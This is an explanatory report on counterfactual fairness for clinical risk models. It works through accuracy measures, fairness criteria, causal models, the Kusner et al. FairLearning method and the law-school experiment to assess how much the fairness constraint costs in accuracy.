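# Counterfactual fairness in prediction and its cost in accuracy for clinical risk models

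## Clinical risk models, measures of their accuracy, and causal models

Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different demographic group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) with fields such as lending, insurance and policing in mind. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, where predictions already guide treatment and a less accurate prediction can hurt the patients the standard is meant to protect. Whether hospitals should use it therefore depends partly on how much it reduces accuracy. Measuring that reduction requires ways of scoring predictions and a precise meaning for "the same patient, but of another sex".

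### Risk models and health records

A clinical risk model takes data about one patient and outputs a probability. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a disease is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that it will develop later. Some models use only a few inputs. UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, started in 2018 with five yes-or-no inputs: age under one year, sex (combined with circumcision status), race, a fever above 39°C, and no other explanation for the fever. It recommends taking a urine sample by catheter if the probability is 2% or more. Its developers removed race in 2022.

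Other models use nearly all the data in the hospital's computers. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network built from the records of 129,633 adults who had stayed in hospital at Stanford since 2010. At 11:59 pm on the night of admission, the network computes the probability that the patient will stay seven days or longer. About 20% of the patients stayed that long (24.5% of men and 16.7% of women).

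An electronic health record can be treated as a dated list of diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, laboratory tests, visits, and clinicians' notes. Pfohl and colleagues reduced each patient's history to 368,117 yes-or-no entries, nearly all of which mark whether a given code appears in the record before the time of prediction. Their network received no notes or measurements, so its input could show that a doctor had ordered a blood test but not the result.

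The task is still in use. *EHRSHOT* (2023), a benchmark for models trained on health records, has the same seven-day cut-off and prediction time, and *X-FEMR* (2026) used it to test a method for explaining such models' outputs. The amount of data available to a model varies widely between patients. Even after *X-FEMR* dropped the shortest quarter of the histories, the rest ranged from 6 to 7,888 events, with an average of about 2,400. Some patients' records in the benchmark cover several decades, according to *EHR-RAG* (2026).

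### Measures of accuracy

Suppose six patients arrive and the model gives them risks of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first and third stay a week or more.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of true cases that a model flags against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. The six patients make eight such pairs. The patient at 0.7 outranks all four short-stay patients, and the patient at 0.3 outranks three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Stanford network reached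 0.851. From here on, this report uses "discrimination" only in this statistical sense and calls the social kind "unfair treatment".

A second measure of ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. A common approximation of the AUPRC takes the precision at each true case in the ranking and averages these values. In the example, the true cases rank first and third, so the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. The AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, since a random ranking scores about the outcome rate. Stanford's 0.582 should therefore be compared with 0.20, not 0.5. Papers on fairness report the AUPRC, but Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical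 decisions*, advise against it because it has no clear interpretation and leaves out the patients whom a model rightly does not flag, who matter in medicine.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about twenty should have the outcome. The crudest check compares the sum of the predicted risks with the number of outcomes. Here the six risks add up to 1.8 and two patients had long stays, which is close. A stricter check, usually made with a plot, looks for agreement at every level of predicted risk. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute difference between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot because a model can overestimate risk in one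 range and underestimate it in another, which a single number does not show.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If all six risks are divided by ten, the order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.875 and the AUPRC still 0.83, but the expected number of long stays falls to 0.18, when there were actually two. Real models have milder calibration errors. ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an excellent AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Such errors matter wherever doctors treat patients above a fixed level of risk. Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Van Calster and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the outcome on ADNEX's own output, which shifted and stretched the probabilities without reordering the patients.

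The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. For the six patients it is (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²)/6, or 0.13. Dividing the risks by ten raises it to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.22 from giving everybody the average risk of one third. This no-information value also depends on the outcome rate p. It equals p(1 − p), or about 0.16 at Stanford, where the network scored 0.115.

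The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so it can favour a badly calibrated model. For example, if 20 of 100 patients will have long stays, a model that gives every patient a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between patients, and its Brier score is 0.16. A model that gives those 20 patients a 70% risk and the others 30% ranks them perfectly but predicts 38 long stays, yet it has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.09. *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to report discrimination and calibration separately. The Brier score is still strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other predictions. It is therefore a sensible measure of how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy, as long as discrimination and calibration are reported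 alongside it.

### Fairness criteria that compare groups

A is the sensitive attribute (such as sex), X is the rest of the record, and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for a long stay. R is the predicted risk, and Ŷ is the yes-or-no prediction made by comparing R with a threshold.

The simplest proposal, fairness through unawareness, just keeps the attribute out of the inputs:

R = f(X)

Leaving race or sex out of a clinical model achieves little, because medical records contain many other variables that indicate them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, mention zip codes, which carry information about race. A single obstetric code is enough to indicate a patient's sex.

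Demographic parity requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

for any two groups a and a′. At Stanford the model would have to flag equal shares of men and women, although long stays are half again as common among men. A model that foresaw every stay correctly would fail the test, and for this reason Pfohl and colleagues consider demographic parity the wrong criterion for most clinical prediction.

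Equalized odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), lets predictions differ between groups to the extent that outcomes do:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1 the formula equalizes true-positive rates, and with y = 0 false-positive rates. A perfect predictor always passes.

Group calibration applies to the risk itself and not to the yes-or-no prediction:

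P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every risk r and every group a

A predicted risk of 20% then means a 20% risk for both men and women. Doctors want this because they would otherwise have to mentally correct the prediction for each group.

Equalized odds and group calibration both sound like things one would want, and in general one cannot have both. The arithmetic is short. Let p be the outcome rate in a group, PPV the precision (the positive predictive value), FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate. True positives make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group and false positives a share (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives the identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerned scores for predicting reoffending:

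FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different outcome rates but the same precision and the same false-negative rate, their false-positive rates must differ, however the model is built. At Stanford's outcome rates, a model with a precision of 60% and a false-negative rate of 40% for both sexes would have a false-positive rate of 13% for men and 8% for women.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for risks that no threshold has yet turned into decisions. In place of equal error rates they ask that patients who have the outcome receive the same average risk in both groups, call it s₁, and that patients who do not have it also receive the same average, s₀. If the risks are calibrated within each group, a group's average risk equals its outcome rate, so

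p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀

Because both groups share s₁ and s₀, the equation has only one solution for p, so the groups must have equal outcome rates. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even when the conditions are met only approximately, the data must still lie close to one of these two special cases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simulated example to show how large the conflict can be. The score is calibrated, and the outcome rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false-positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 nearly equalizes the error rates. But then a person in group B with a risk of 0.4 is flagged while a person in group A with the same risk is not, and precision in group B drops to about 54%,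 compared with 73% in group A.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a risk model can be calibrated in every group and also have equal discrimination, measured by AUROC, in every group. But when outcome rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, such a model cannot give identical distributions of risk to patients with the same outcome in different groups.

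### Causal models and counterfactuals

Each of the four criteria concerns either patterns in the data or which inputs the model uses. None of them covers the complaint that a particular patient would have received a different risk estimate had she been a man. That complaint is about causes, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) divides questions into three levels. The lowest level, "seeing", includes ordinary prediction and questions such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. The second, "doing", concerns the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will make a headache go away. The highest, "imagining", concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away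 anyway. Information from one level cannot by itself answer questions from a higher one. For example, a randomized trial can show how often aspirin works, but not what would have happened to a particular person on a particular occasion without it.

A structural causal model can be used to answer questions at all three levels. It consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables (U) with a probability distribution, and one equation for each observed variable that states how its direct causes and the background variables produce it. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, use hospital examples to explain two common terms for positions in the graph, mediator and confounder. A mediator lies on a path between cause and effect. For example, treatment is a mediator when the severity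 of an illness determines the treatment and the treatment affects survival. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, which creates an association between them that is not causal.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an invented population in which this matters greatly. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients, and none of the others, have high blood pressure. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the others. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

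The drug does harm on average, even though the records show that 74% of treated patients survived, against 32% of untreated ones. If we intervened to give everyone the drug, only the resistant quarter would survive, which is 25%. If we gave it to no one, survival would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%. Treated patients did better in the records because doctors had given the drug mainly to people who were likely to live anyway.

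Next take a patient who went untreated and died. Would the drug have saved him? No experiment can settle this, but the model can, in three steps that Kusner and colleagues set out following Pearl:

1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables. Most resistant patients get the drug or survive without it, so among patients who went untreated and died only about 2% were resistant.
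2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the drug with the constant "treated".
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered equations forward with the updated background variables. The drug saves only resistant patients, so the probability that it would have saved this man is about 2%.

The same procedure produces a counterfactual patient. In a toy example with made-up numbers, let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let U stand for general frailty, and suppose that a patient's number of earlier hospital admissions equals 1 + A + U. A risk model adds five percentage points for each earlier admission, so a man with four admissions gets a risk of 20%. Abduction gives U = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, action sets A to 0, and prediction gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 admissions and a risk of 15%. The counterfactual patient has this man's frailty and differs from him only in sex and what sex affects. She is neither a real woman from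 the records nor the average woman. Counterfactual fairness rules out the five-point gap between them. Leaving sex out of the inputs does not close the gap, since this risk model already omits it.

The gap in the toy calculation depends on the term A in the equation for earlier admissions. Without that term, the counterfactual patient would also have four admissions and the gap would disappear. Hospital records alone cannot supply the right equation, however many patients they cover, because they are data from the lowest of Pearl's levels. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level. Researchers also cannot run a trial that assigns patients a sex or a race at random. Constructing a counterfactual patient therefore requires causal assumptions from outside the data.

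## What counterfactual fairness requires and how the first predictors were built

Once somebody has written down a causal model, the criterion itself takes one line. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every group a,

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′ to which the person could have belonged. Here Ŷ can be a number, such as a risk or an expected exam grade, as well as a yes or no.

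Both sides of the formula condition on the same facts, that this patient's record is x and her group is a. The formula therefore compares the patient with herself, never with somebody from another group. The abduction step uses the same facts as evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables U. The subscript shows whether the prediction comes from the actual or the counterfactual world. On the left, A keeps its actual value, so Ŷₐ is the prediction the patient receives. On the right, one sets A to a′, recomputes everything that A affects, and runs the same predictor on the resulting counterfactual record.

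The U in parentheses means that both predictions rest on the same background variables. Silva (2024), one of the four original authors, explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that U is capitalized because it is a random variable, since a record often leaves several values possible. A patient's frailty might be 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, and then each side of the formula is a distribution of predictions. If the record determines U exactly and the predictor adds no randomness, the formula is an equality between two numbers, and the difference between them is the counterfactual gap.

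Kusner and colleagues also considered a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one. It differs from the original only for a predictor that adds separate random noise in each world, so that the predictions have the same distribution but are almost never equal. Silva sees no practical use in covering such cases.

The formula for counterfactual fairness does not include the outcome Y. A predictor that flips a coin satisfies it, as Silva notes, and so does one that gives every patient the average risk. Accuracy matters only in the next step, which is to find the predictor with the smallest error among those that satisfy the formula.

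### Why non-descendants of A are safe inputs

A descendant of A is any variable reachable from A by following arrows in the causal graph. If sex affects the chance of a heart attack, and a heart attack affects the number of blood tests, then that number is a descendant of sex. Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of only non-descendants of A.

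To see why, let W be any variable that is not a descendant of A. The equation for W contains its direct causes and some background variables, and none of those causes can be A or a descendant of A, since W would then be a descendant too. Abduction starts from the same x and a on both sides of the formula, so it gives the same probabilities for U. Action replaces the equation for A, on which W does not depend. Prediction then gives the same W in both worlds for each value of U. Any function of such variables is therefore also the same in both worlds, and so is its distribution.

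A counterfactually fair predictor may still use A and its descendants, as long as their influence cancels out. Suppose again that the number of earlier admissions equals 1 + A + U, with A = 1 for men. A predictor that subtracts A from this number uses both sex and something that sex affects, but its result is 1 + U, which does not depend on sex. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) therefore describes the task as building a predictor that would not be a descendant of A if added to the graph.

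The lemma also allows a predictor to use some variables that seem inappropriate. A mother's race, for example, is allowed because it is a cause of her child's race and therefore not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues replied that anyone who objects to this has left something off the list of sensitive attributes, and that the list should normally include the causes of the attributes already on it. Some later papers treat this as a rule built into the criterion, but Silva denies that it ever was one. Choosing which attributes are sensitive is a value judgement, and the definition takes that choice as given.

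A predictor that is always correct can still violate counterfactual fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, prejudiced employers refuse to hire people from one group, and people without jobs default on loans, so default is a descendant of group membership. A bank that predicted every default correctly would violate counterfactual fairness, because some applicants would have had jobs and repaid their loans if they had belonged to another group. The same bank would satisfy equalized odds. Counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy when the protected attribute A affects the outcome, because a fair predictor can only predict the part of the outcome that A does not cause.

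### Two people with the same record

If a man and a woman have each had four earlier admissions, the equation above gives him a frailty of 2 and her a frailty of 3, because being male accounts for one of his admissions. A predictor based on frailty gives her the higher risk, although their records differ only in sex.

A counterfactually fair predictor can give different predictions to people with the same X. Kusner and colleagues show this with the equation X = A + U and the predictor λU, where λ is not zero. Among people who share the value x, those in group a have U = x − a and those in group a′ have U = x − a′, so their predictions differ by λ times the difference between a and a′. This looks unfair if similar patients should receive similar predictions and "similar" means "having the same X". But counterfactual fairness compares predictions for the same person in two worlds, not for different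 people with different background variables. Each person's U is the same in both worlds, so the counterfactual gap is λU − λU = 0.

Silva argues that the comparison at equal X does not measure a causal effect on anybody, because if A affects X, the same person would generally not have had the same X in the other group. One could instead compare averages under an intervention, requiring the share of positive predictions to be the same if everyone were in group a as if everyone were in group a′. A predictor could meet this requirement and still treat half the population much worse and the other half much better because of A, as long as the effects on the two halves cancel out.

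Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic objected that counterfactuals of this kind can themselves be unfair. In an example of theirs that Silva quotes, a law school applicant has a disability that halves her study time, yet she earns average grades. She is presumably exceptional, they wrote, but a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as average. Silva responds by comparing her with an applicant who has the same score x and no disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, she would have scored x or more without it, and the other applicant would have scored x or less with it. A predictor that rises with both a person's score with the disability and their score without it therefore ranks her at least as high as the other applicant. But how much credit she gets still depends on the equation assumed for the disability's effect, and an equation that adds the same number of points for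 everyone may give her too little.

### How leaving out race can create unfairness

Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict each owner's accident rate, Y, and can see whether the car is red, X. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Drivers of one race tend to prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anybody else and have no more accidents. Aggressiveness is the background variable U. In linear form,

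X = αA + βU

Y = γU

If the insurer leaves out race and regresses accidents on colour alone, the slope is

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U))

This is not zero, so changing A from 0 to 1 changes the prediction λX by λα. Drivers of that race pay more because of a taste in colours that has nothing to do with accidents. If the insurer puts race into the regression as well, the result is

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

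Substituting αA + βU for X makes the two terms in A cancel, leaving γU. A red car is weaker evidence of aggression when the driver belongs to a group that likes red cars anyway, and the regression can correct for this only if race is an input. In this graph, any non-constant predictor that uses only colour violates the criterion.

In this example, the fair predictor is also the most accurate one. It also satisfies demographic parity, though researchers later disputed how far the two criteria overlap. But the example works only because race has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues give two other examples in which the sensitive attribute does affect the outcome. In one, segregation influences where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. In the other, gender affects both students' grades and their later success. In both cases, a regression on all the variables,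 including the sensitive attribute, violates counterfactual fairness.

### A worked example with a laboratory value

Clinical prediction often resembles the example of gender and grades, because the sensitive attribute may affect the outcome as well as the record. Suppose that A is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that U, the hidden severity of an illness, is standard normal (it has mean 0 and variance 1). A laboratory value and a later outcome follow the equations

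X = U + 0.8A

Y = U + 0.5A + noise

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else. A higher Y means a worse outcome. One patient has A = 1 and X = 1.5.

Abduction gives U = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Setting A to 0 and recomputing X gives the counterfactual patient a laboratory value of 0.7.

The full predictor uses both X and A. Since U equals X − 0.8A, the best prediction of Y is X − 0.8A + 0.5A, or X − 0.3A. This prediction is 1.2 for the patient and 0.7 for the counterfactual patient, and the gap of 0.5 equals the effect of A on the outcome.

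A linear regression on X alone, without A, has a slope equal to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1.1, where 0.25 is the variance of A. The variance of X is 1 + 0.8² × 0.25, or 1.16. The slope is therefore 1.1/1.16 = 0.948, and the intercept is −0.129. Because the two laboratory values differ by 0.8, the gap is 0.948 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is about 50% larger than when the regression included A.

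A fair predictor uses only U. The best one under squared error is U + 0.25, where 0.25 is the average contribution of A across the population.

| Predictor | Patient (A = 1, X = 1.5) | Counterfactual patient (A = 0, X = 0.7) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| X only | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| U only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Leaving out A can also narrow the gap. If we replace the 0.5 in the equation for Y with another positive effect η, the full predictor has a gap of η and the predictor without A has a gap of about 0.69 + 0.14η. The two gaps are equal at η = 0.8, so dropping A widens the gap below that value and narrows it above. We therefore need to know how strongly A affects the outcome compared with the inputs to tell whether unawareness helps or hurts.

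The fair prediction for this patient is 0.95, which is 0.25 lower than the 1.2 one should expect for her. Anyone who thinks that part of this gap is legitimate medical information needs a path-specific version of the criterion, which removes some of A's effects and keeps others. Silva discusses the same problem for students and borrowers. An applicant whose circumstances lowered her test scores may face the same circumstances after admission, so admitting her on a fair prediction may not help her. Silva suggests using ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases, and also thinks that institutions should bear more of the consequences when people fail. The second suggestion does not transfer well to a hospital, because a bank or a government can absorb part of a bad loan, but nobody can take over a patient's illness if a prediction that is too low delays her treatment.

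### Three levels of causal assumption

The calculation was easy because the example included an equation for X. In practice, someone has to justify the causal model, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions, from weakest to strongest.

At Level 1 the predictor uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. Researchers need to know which variables A affects, but not how, because the lemma guarantees that any such predictor is counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) starts from the same lemma and covers cases in which researchers know only some of the arrows in the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues expected that many problems would have few, if any, observed variables that are not descendants of demographic attributes, which would leave a Level 1 predictor with little or nothing to use.

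Health records are close to the worst case, because a patient's sex and race precede every entry and could affect it. A diagnosis code can be kept only if sex has no effect on the chance of getting the disease, the decision to see a doctor, the tests the doctor orders or what the doctor writes down. The same condition applies to the absence of a code, since a missing diagnosis can mean that nobody looked, and to the prescriptions, procedures and visits among the Stanford network's 368,117 entries. The problem is even clearer when age is the sensitive attribute, because older patients have had more time to collect entries of every kind. The weekday of an emergency admission might be usable, but a model with little more than that would probably do hardly better than guessing.

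At Level 2, the modeller uses knowledge of the field to postulate hidden background variables, such as frailty, that influence the observed ones without fully determining them. The record then gives a probability distribution for U instead of a single value. Suppose the laboratory test in the worked example had an additional random error with the same variance as U. After subtracting 0.8 for group membership, 0.7 would remain, and on average half of it would be error. The patient's severity would then have a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.5. The predictor still uses information from X, but only through this uncertain estimate of U.

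This approach depends heavily on what the modeller believes the hidden variable represents. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues analysed 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. They assumed that race and a hidden variable independent of race, which they called "criminality", together caused searches, arrests and the use of force. The variable covers everything about a person other than race that led officers to act, and nothing but its name identifies it as criminality. The researchers did not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model and meant it as an illustration.

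Level 3 assumes a fully deterministic model, for example one in which every observed variable is a function of its direct causes plus an error term. The modeller fits the function, subtracts its output from the observed value, and uses the remainder as an input. In the worked example, this remainder was 1.5 − 0.8. Level 3 extracts the most information from the record but requires the strongest assumption, that the error term is a property of the patient that would have been the same in the other group. Data alone cannot confirm this. Silva describes such single error terms as illustrations of an ideal procedure, not as part of the definition.

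### The FairLearning algorithm

For predictors that use hidden variables, Kusner and colleagues give a short procedure called FairLearning. Its lines amount to the following:

1. Take a set of training data D and a causal model M.
2. For each patient in D, draw m values of U from the distribution that M implies for a patient with that x and a.
3. Replace the patient's row (a, x, y) with m rows, each of which contains one of the drawn values: (a, x, y, u).
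4. Choose the parameters θ of a predictor g so that g(u, w) has the smallest total loss against y over all the new rows. Here w stands for the observed variables that are not descendants of A.
5. End, and keep those parameters.

The draws in line 2 usually come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution too complicated to calculate directly. The predictor in line 4 can be anything from a logistic regression to a neural network. For a new patient, one draws values of U in the same way, computes g for each, and reports the average.

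In the worked example, X and A determine U, so every draw for the patient with A = 1 and X = 1.5 equals 0.7, and the m new rows are identical. With a linear g and squared loss, the fit in line 4 is U + 0.25, and the reported prediction is 0.95. With the noisy test, the draws would scatter around 0.35.

The algorithm uses the sensitive attribute and its descendants to infer U in line 2 but excludes them from the predictor's inputs in line 4. Fairness through unawareness, by contrast, omits A but gives the predictor all of A's effects on the record. The outcome y is used to train the predictor in line 4 but not to infer U in line 2, because a new patient's outcome is unknown at the time of prediction. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a review by the same four researchers, adds that they purposely avoid relying on any equation for Y. An analyst can therefore be wrong about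 how A affects the outcome and still get a fair predictor. An error in the equations for X is more serious, because it corrupts the draws in line 2 and none of the later lines would reveal it.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from two sensitive attributes, race and sex, along with undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest. They thought that race and sex affect all the other variables, so Level 1 left them with no inputs.

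For Level 2 they postulated one hidden variable, the student's knowledge K, with a standard normal distribution. In the causal graph, arrows run from K, race and sex to each of the three observed results:

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + r₁·race + s₁·sex, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂·race + s₂·sex))

first-year grade ~ Normal(w₃K + r₃·race + s₃·sex, 1)

They estimated K for every student by sampling and predicted the first-year grade from K alone. They called this predictor Fair K.

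The Level 3 model drops knowledge from the graph. Race and sex still affect GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade, and each of these has its own error term, which may be correlated with the others. The predictor, called Fair Add, is built by regressing GPA and LSAT score separately on race and sex, then using the two residuals to predict the first-year grade. A student with an average GPA from a group with low GPAs has a positive GPA residual, which raises the predicted grade.

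The paper measures accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades, so lower is better. It does not give the RMSE of a predictor that guesses the average grade for everyone, which makes its results hard to judge on their own. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that baseline for 20,412 white, Black and Asian students from the same survey, with race as the only sensitive attribute.

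| Predictor | Inputs to the final prediction | RMSE, race and sex sensitive (21,790 students) | RMSE, race sensitive (20,412 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | not reported | 0.940 |
| Full | all features | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 | 0.917 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Fair Add | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | not reported |

Kusner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, and it is small relative to the full predictor's error, which Fair Add exceeds by 5% and Fair K by 6%. But even the full predictor does little better than guessing. If guessing also had an error of about 0.940 in the 2017 sample, the full predictor reduced that error by 0.067, Fair Add by 0.022 and Fair K by 0.011. Fair Add would then have lost two thirds of the full predictor's improvement over guessing, and Fair K five sixths.

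The 2017 numbers seem reliable. *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, a replication, obtained 0.873, 0.896, 0.936 and 0.918. Yet in the sample that Tian and colleagues used, Fair K gave up only a little over a third of the full predictor's improvement, and it was more accurate than the predictor without race, whereas in 2017 it had been less accurate. The red-car example shows how a fair predictor can be more accurate than one without race, since it can use race to interpret the other inputs. The two experiments differ in their sensitive attributes, students and type of regression, and neither shows which difference matters.

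Fair K probably did worse than Fair Add in 2017 because it reduces GPA and LSAT to a single estimate of general knowledge. Any other information in those scores is lost, even if it is unrelated to race and sex. A simulation in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows the same effect. Fair K had an RMSE of 0.642, while a newer method that kept more of the observed variables reached 0.585 with almost no counterfactual unfairness. The accuracy results favour the simpler approach raised by a reviewer of the paper by Kusner and colleagues, who asked why they did not just regress race and sex out of the scores and skip the Bayesian model.

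Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the two ordinary predictors were unfair. No one can observe what a student's grades would be if she had a different race, so they assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and used it to generate data for students with their actual and altered race and sex. The full predictor's predictions shifted whenever race changed. The predictions made without race and sex shifted less, as one would expect if race affects first-year grades more strongly than it affects the inputs. Changing sex made little difference to either predictor, because sex had only weak effects on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model.

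This test assumes that the causal model is correct, and Fair K would pass it by construction. Fair Add would not satisfy it exactly, because race multiplies the expected LSAT score in the Level 2 model, so subtracting a group average does not remove all of race's influence. Kusner and colleagues defended their approach by saying that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that obey the assumptions, and that robustness is a matter for later work. One reviewer had asked for experiments with violated assumptions and measurement error, and for a discussion of selection bias.

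In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball, Kusner, Silva and colleagues built a fair law-school predictor on the assumption that the error terms of GPA and LSAT are independent. They then supposed that an unmeasured common cause makes the errors correlated, generated counterfactual students from the model with correlated errors, and measured the average squared gap between predictions for actual and counterfactual students. The gap rose as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, but at every level it stayed below the values for the two ordinary predictors. A second experiment, which predicted the health of British National Health Service staff from a survey, had the same result. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the fair predictor, because for the ordinary predictors they measured the distance from the fair predictor's output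 instead of the gap between actual and counterfactual people.

The four original authors meanwhile took a different approach in *When Worlds Collide*, also from 2017. They acknowledge that nobody can generally validate every implication of a causal model without further assumptions. Their method lets an analyst propose several competing models and train one predictor that keeps the counterfactual gap small in all of them.

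## How the criterion relates to demographic parity and equalized odds

In the worked example with the laboratory value, the outcome averages 0 among patients with A = 0 and 0.5 among patients with A = 1. The fair predictor, U + 0.25, averages 0.25 in both groups. Because U has the same distribution in both groups, so does the predictor, and it therefore satisfies demographic parity.

Demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when a disease is more common in one group. If counterfactual fairness always implies demographic parity, it has the same problem in medicine. If the two criteria are equivalent, hospitals could skip the causal model and equalize the distributions of predicted risk across groups.

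The fair predictor in this example does not satisfy equalized odds, which requires patients with the same outcome to have the same distribution of predictions in both groups. Suppose the noise in the equation for Y has variance 1. Membership in group A = 1 adds 0.5 to a patient's outcome, so among patients with the same outcome, those with A = 1 have a lower U, by 0.25 on average. Their predictions are lower by the same amount. For their hospital experiments, Pfohl and colleagues used a variant of counterfactual fairness that extends equalized odds.

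### When counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, proved the implication for causal models in which U is independent of A. Take everyone in group a and average both sides of the definition of counterfactual fairness over their records. The left side becomes the distribution of predictions that group a actually receives. The right side becomes the distribution the same people would receive in group a′. Since U is independent of A, they have the same mix of background variables as the people who really are in group a′, so they would also get the same distribution of predictions:

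P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

The first equality follows from averaging the counterfactual fairness condition, and the second follows from the independence of U and A. Together they imply demographic parity. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic had independently proved the same result a few months earlier.

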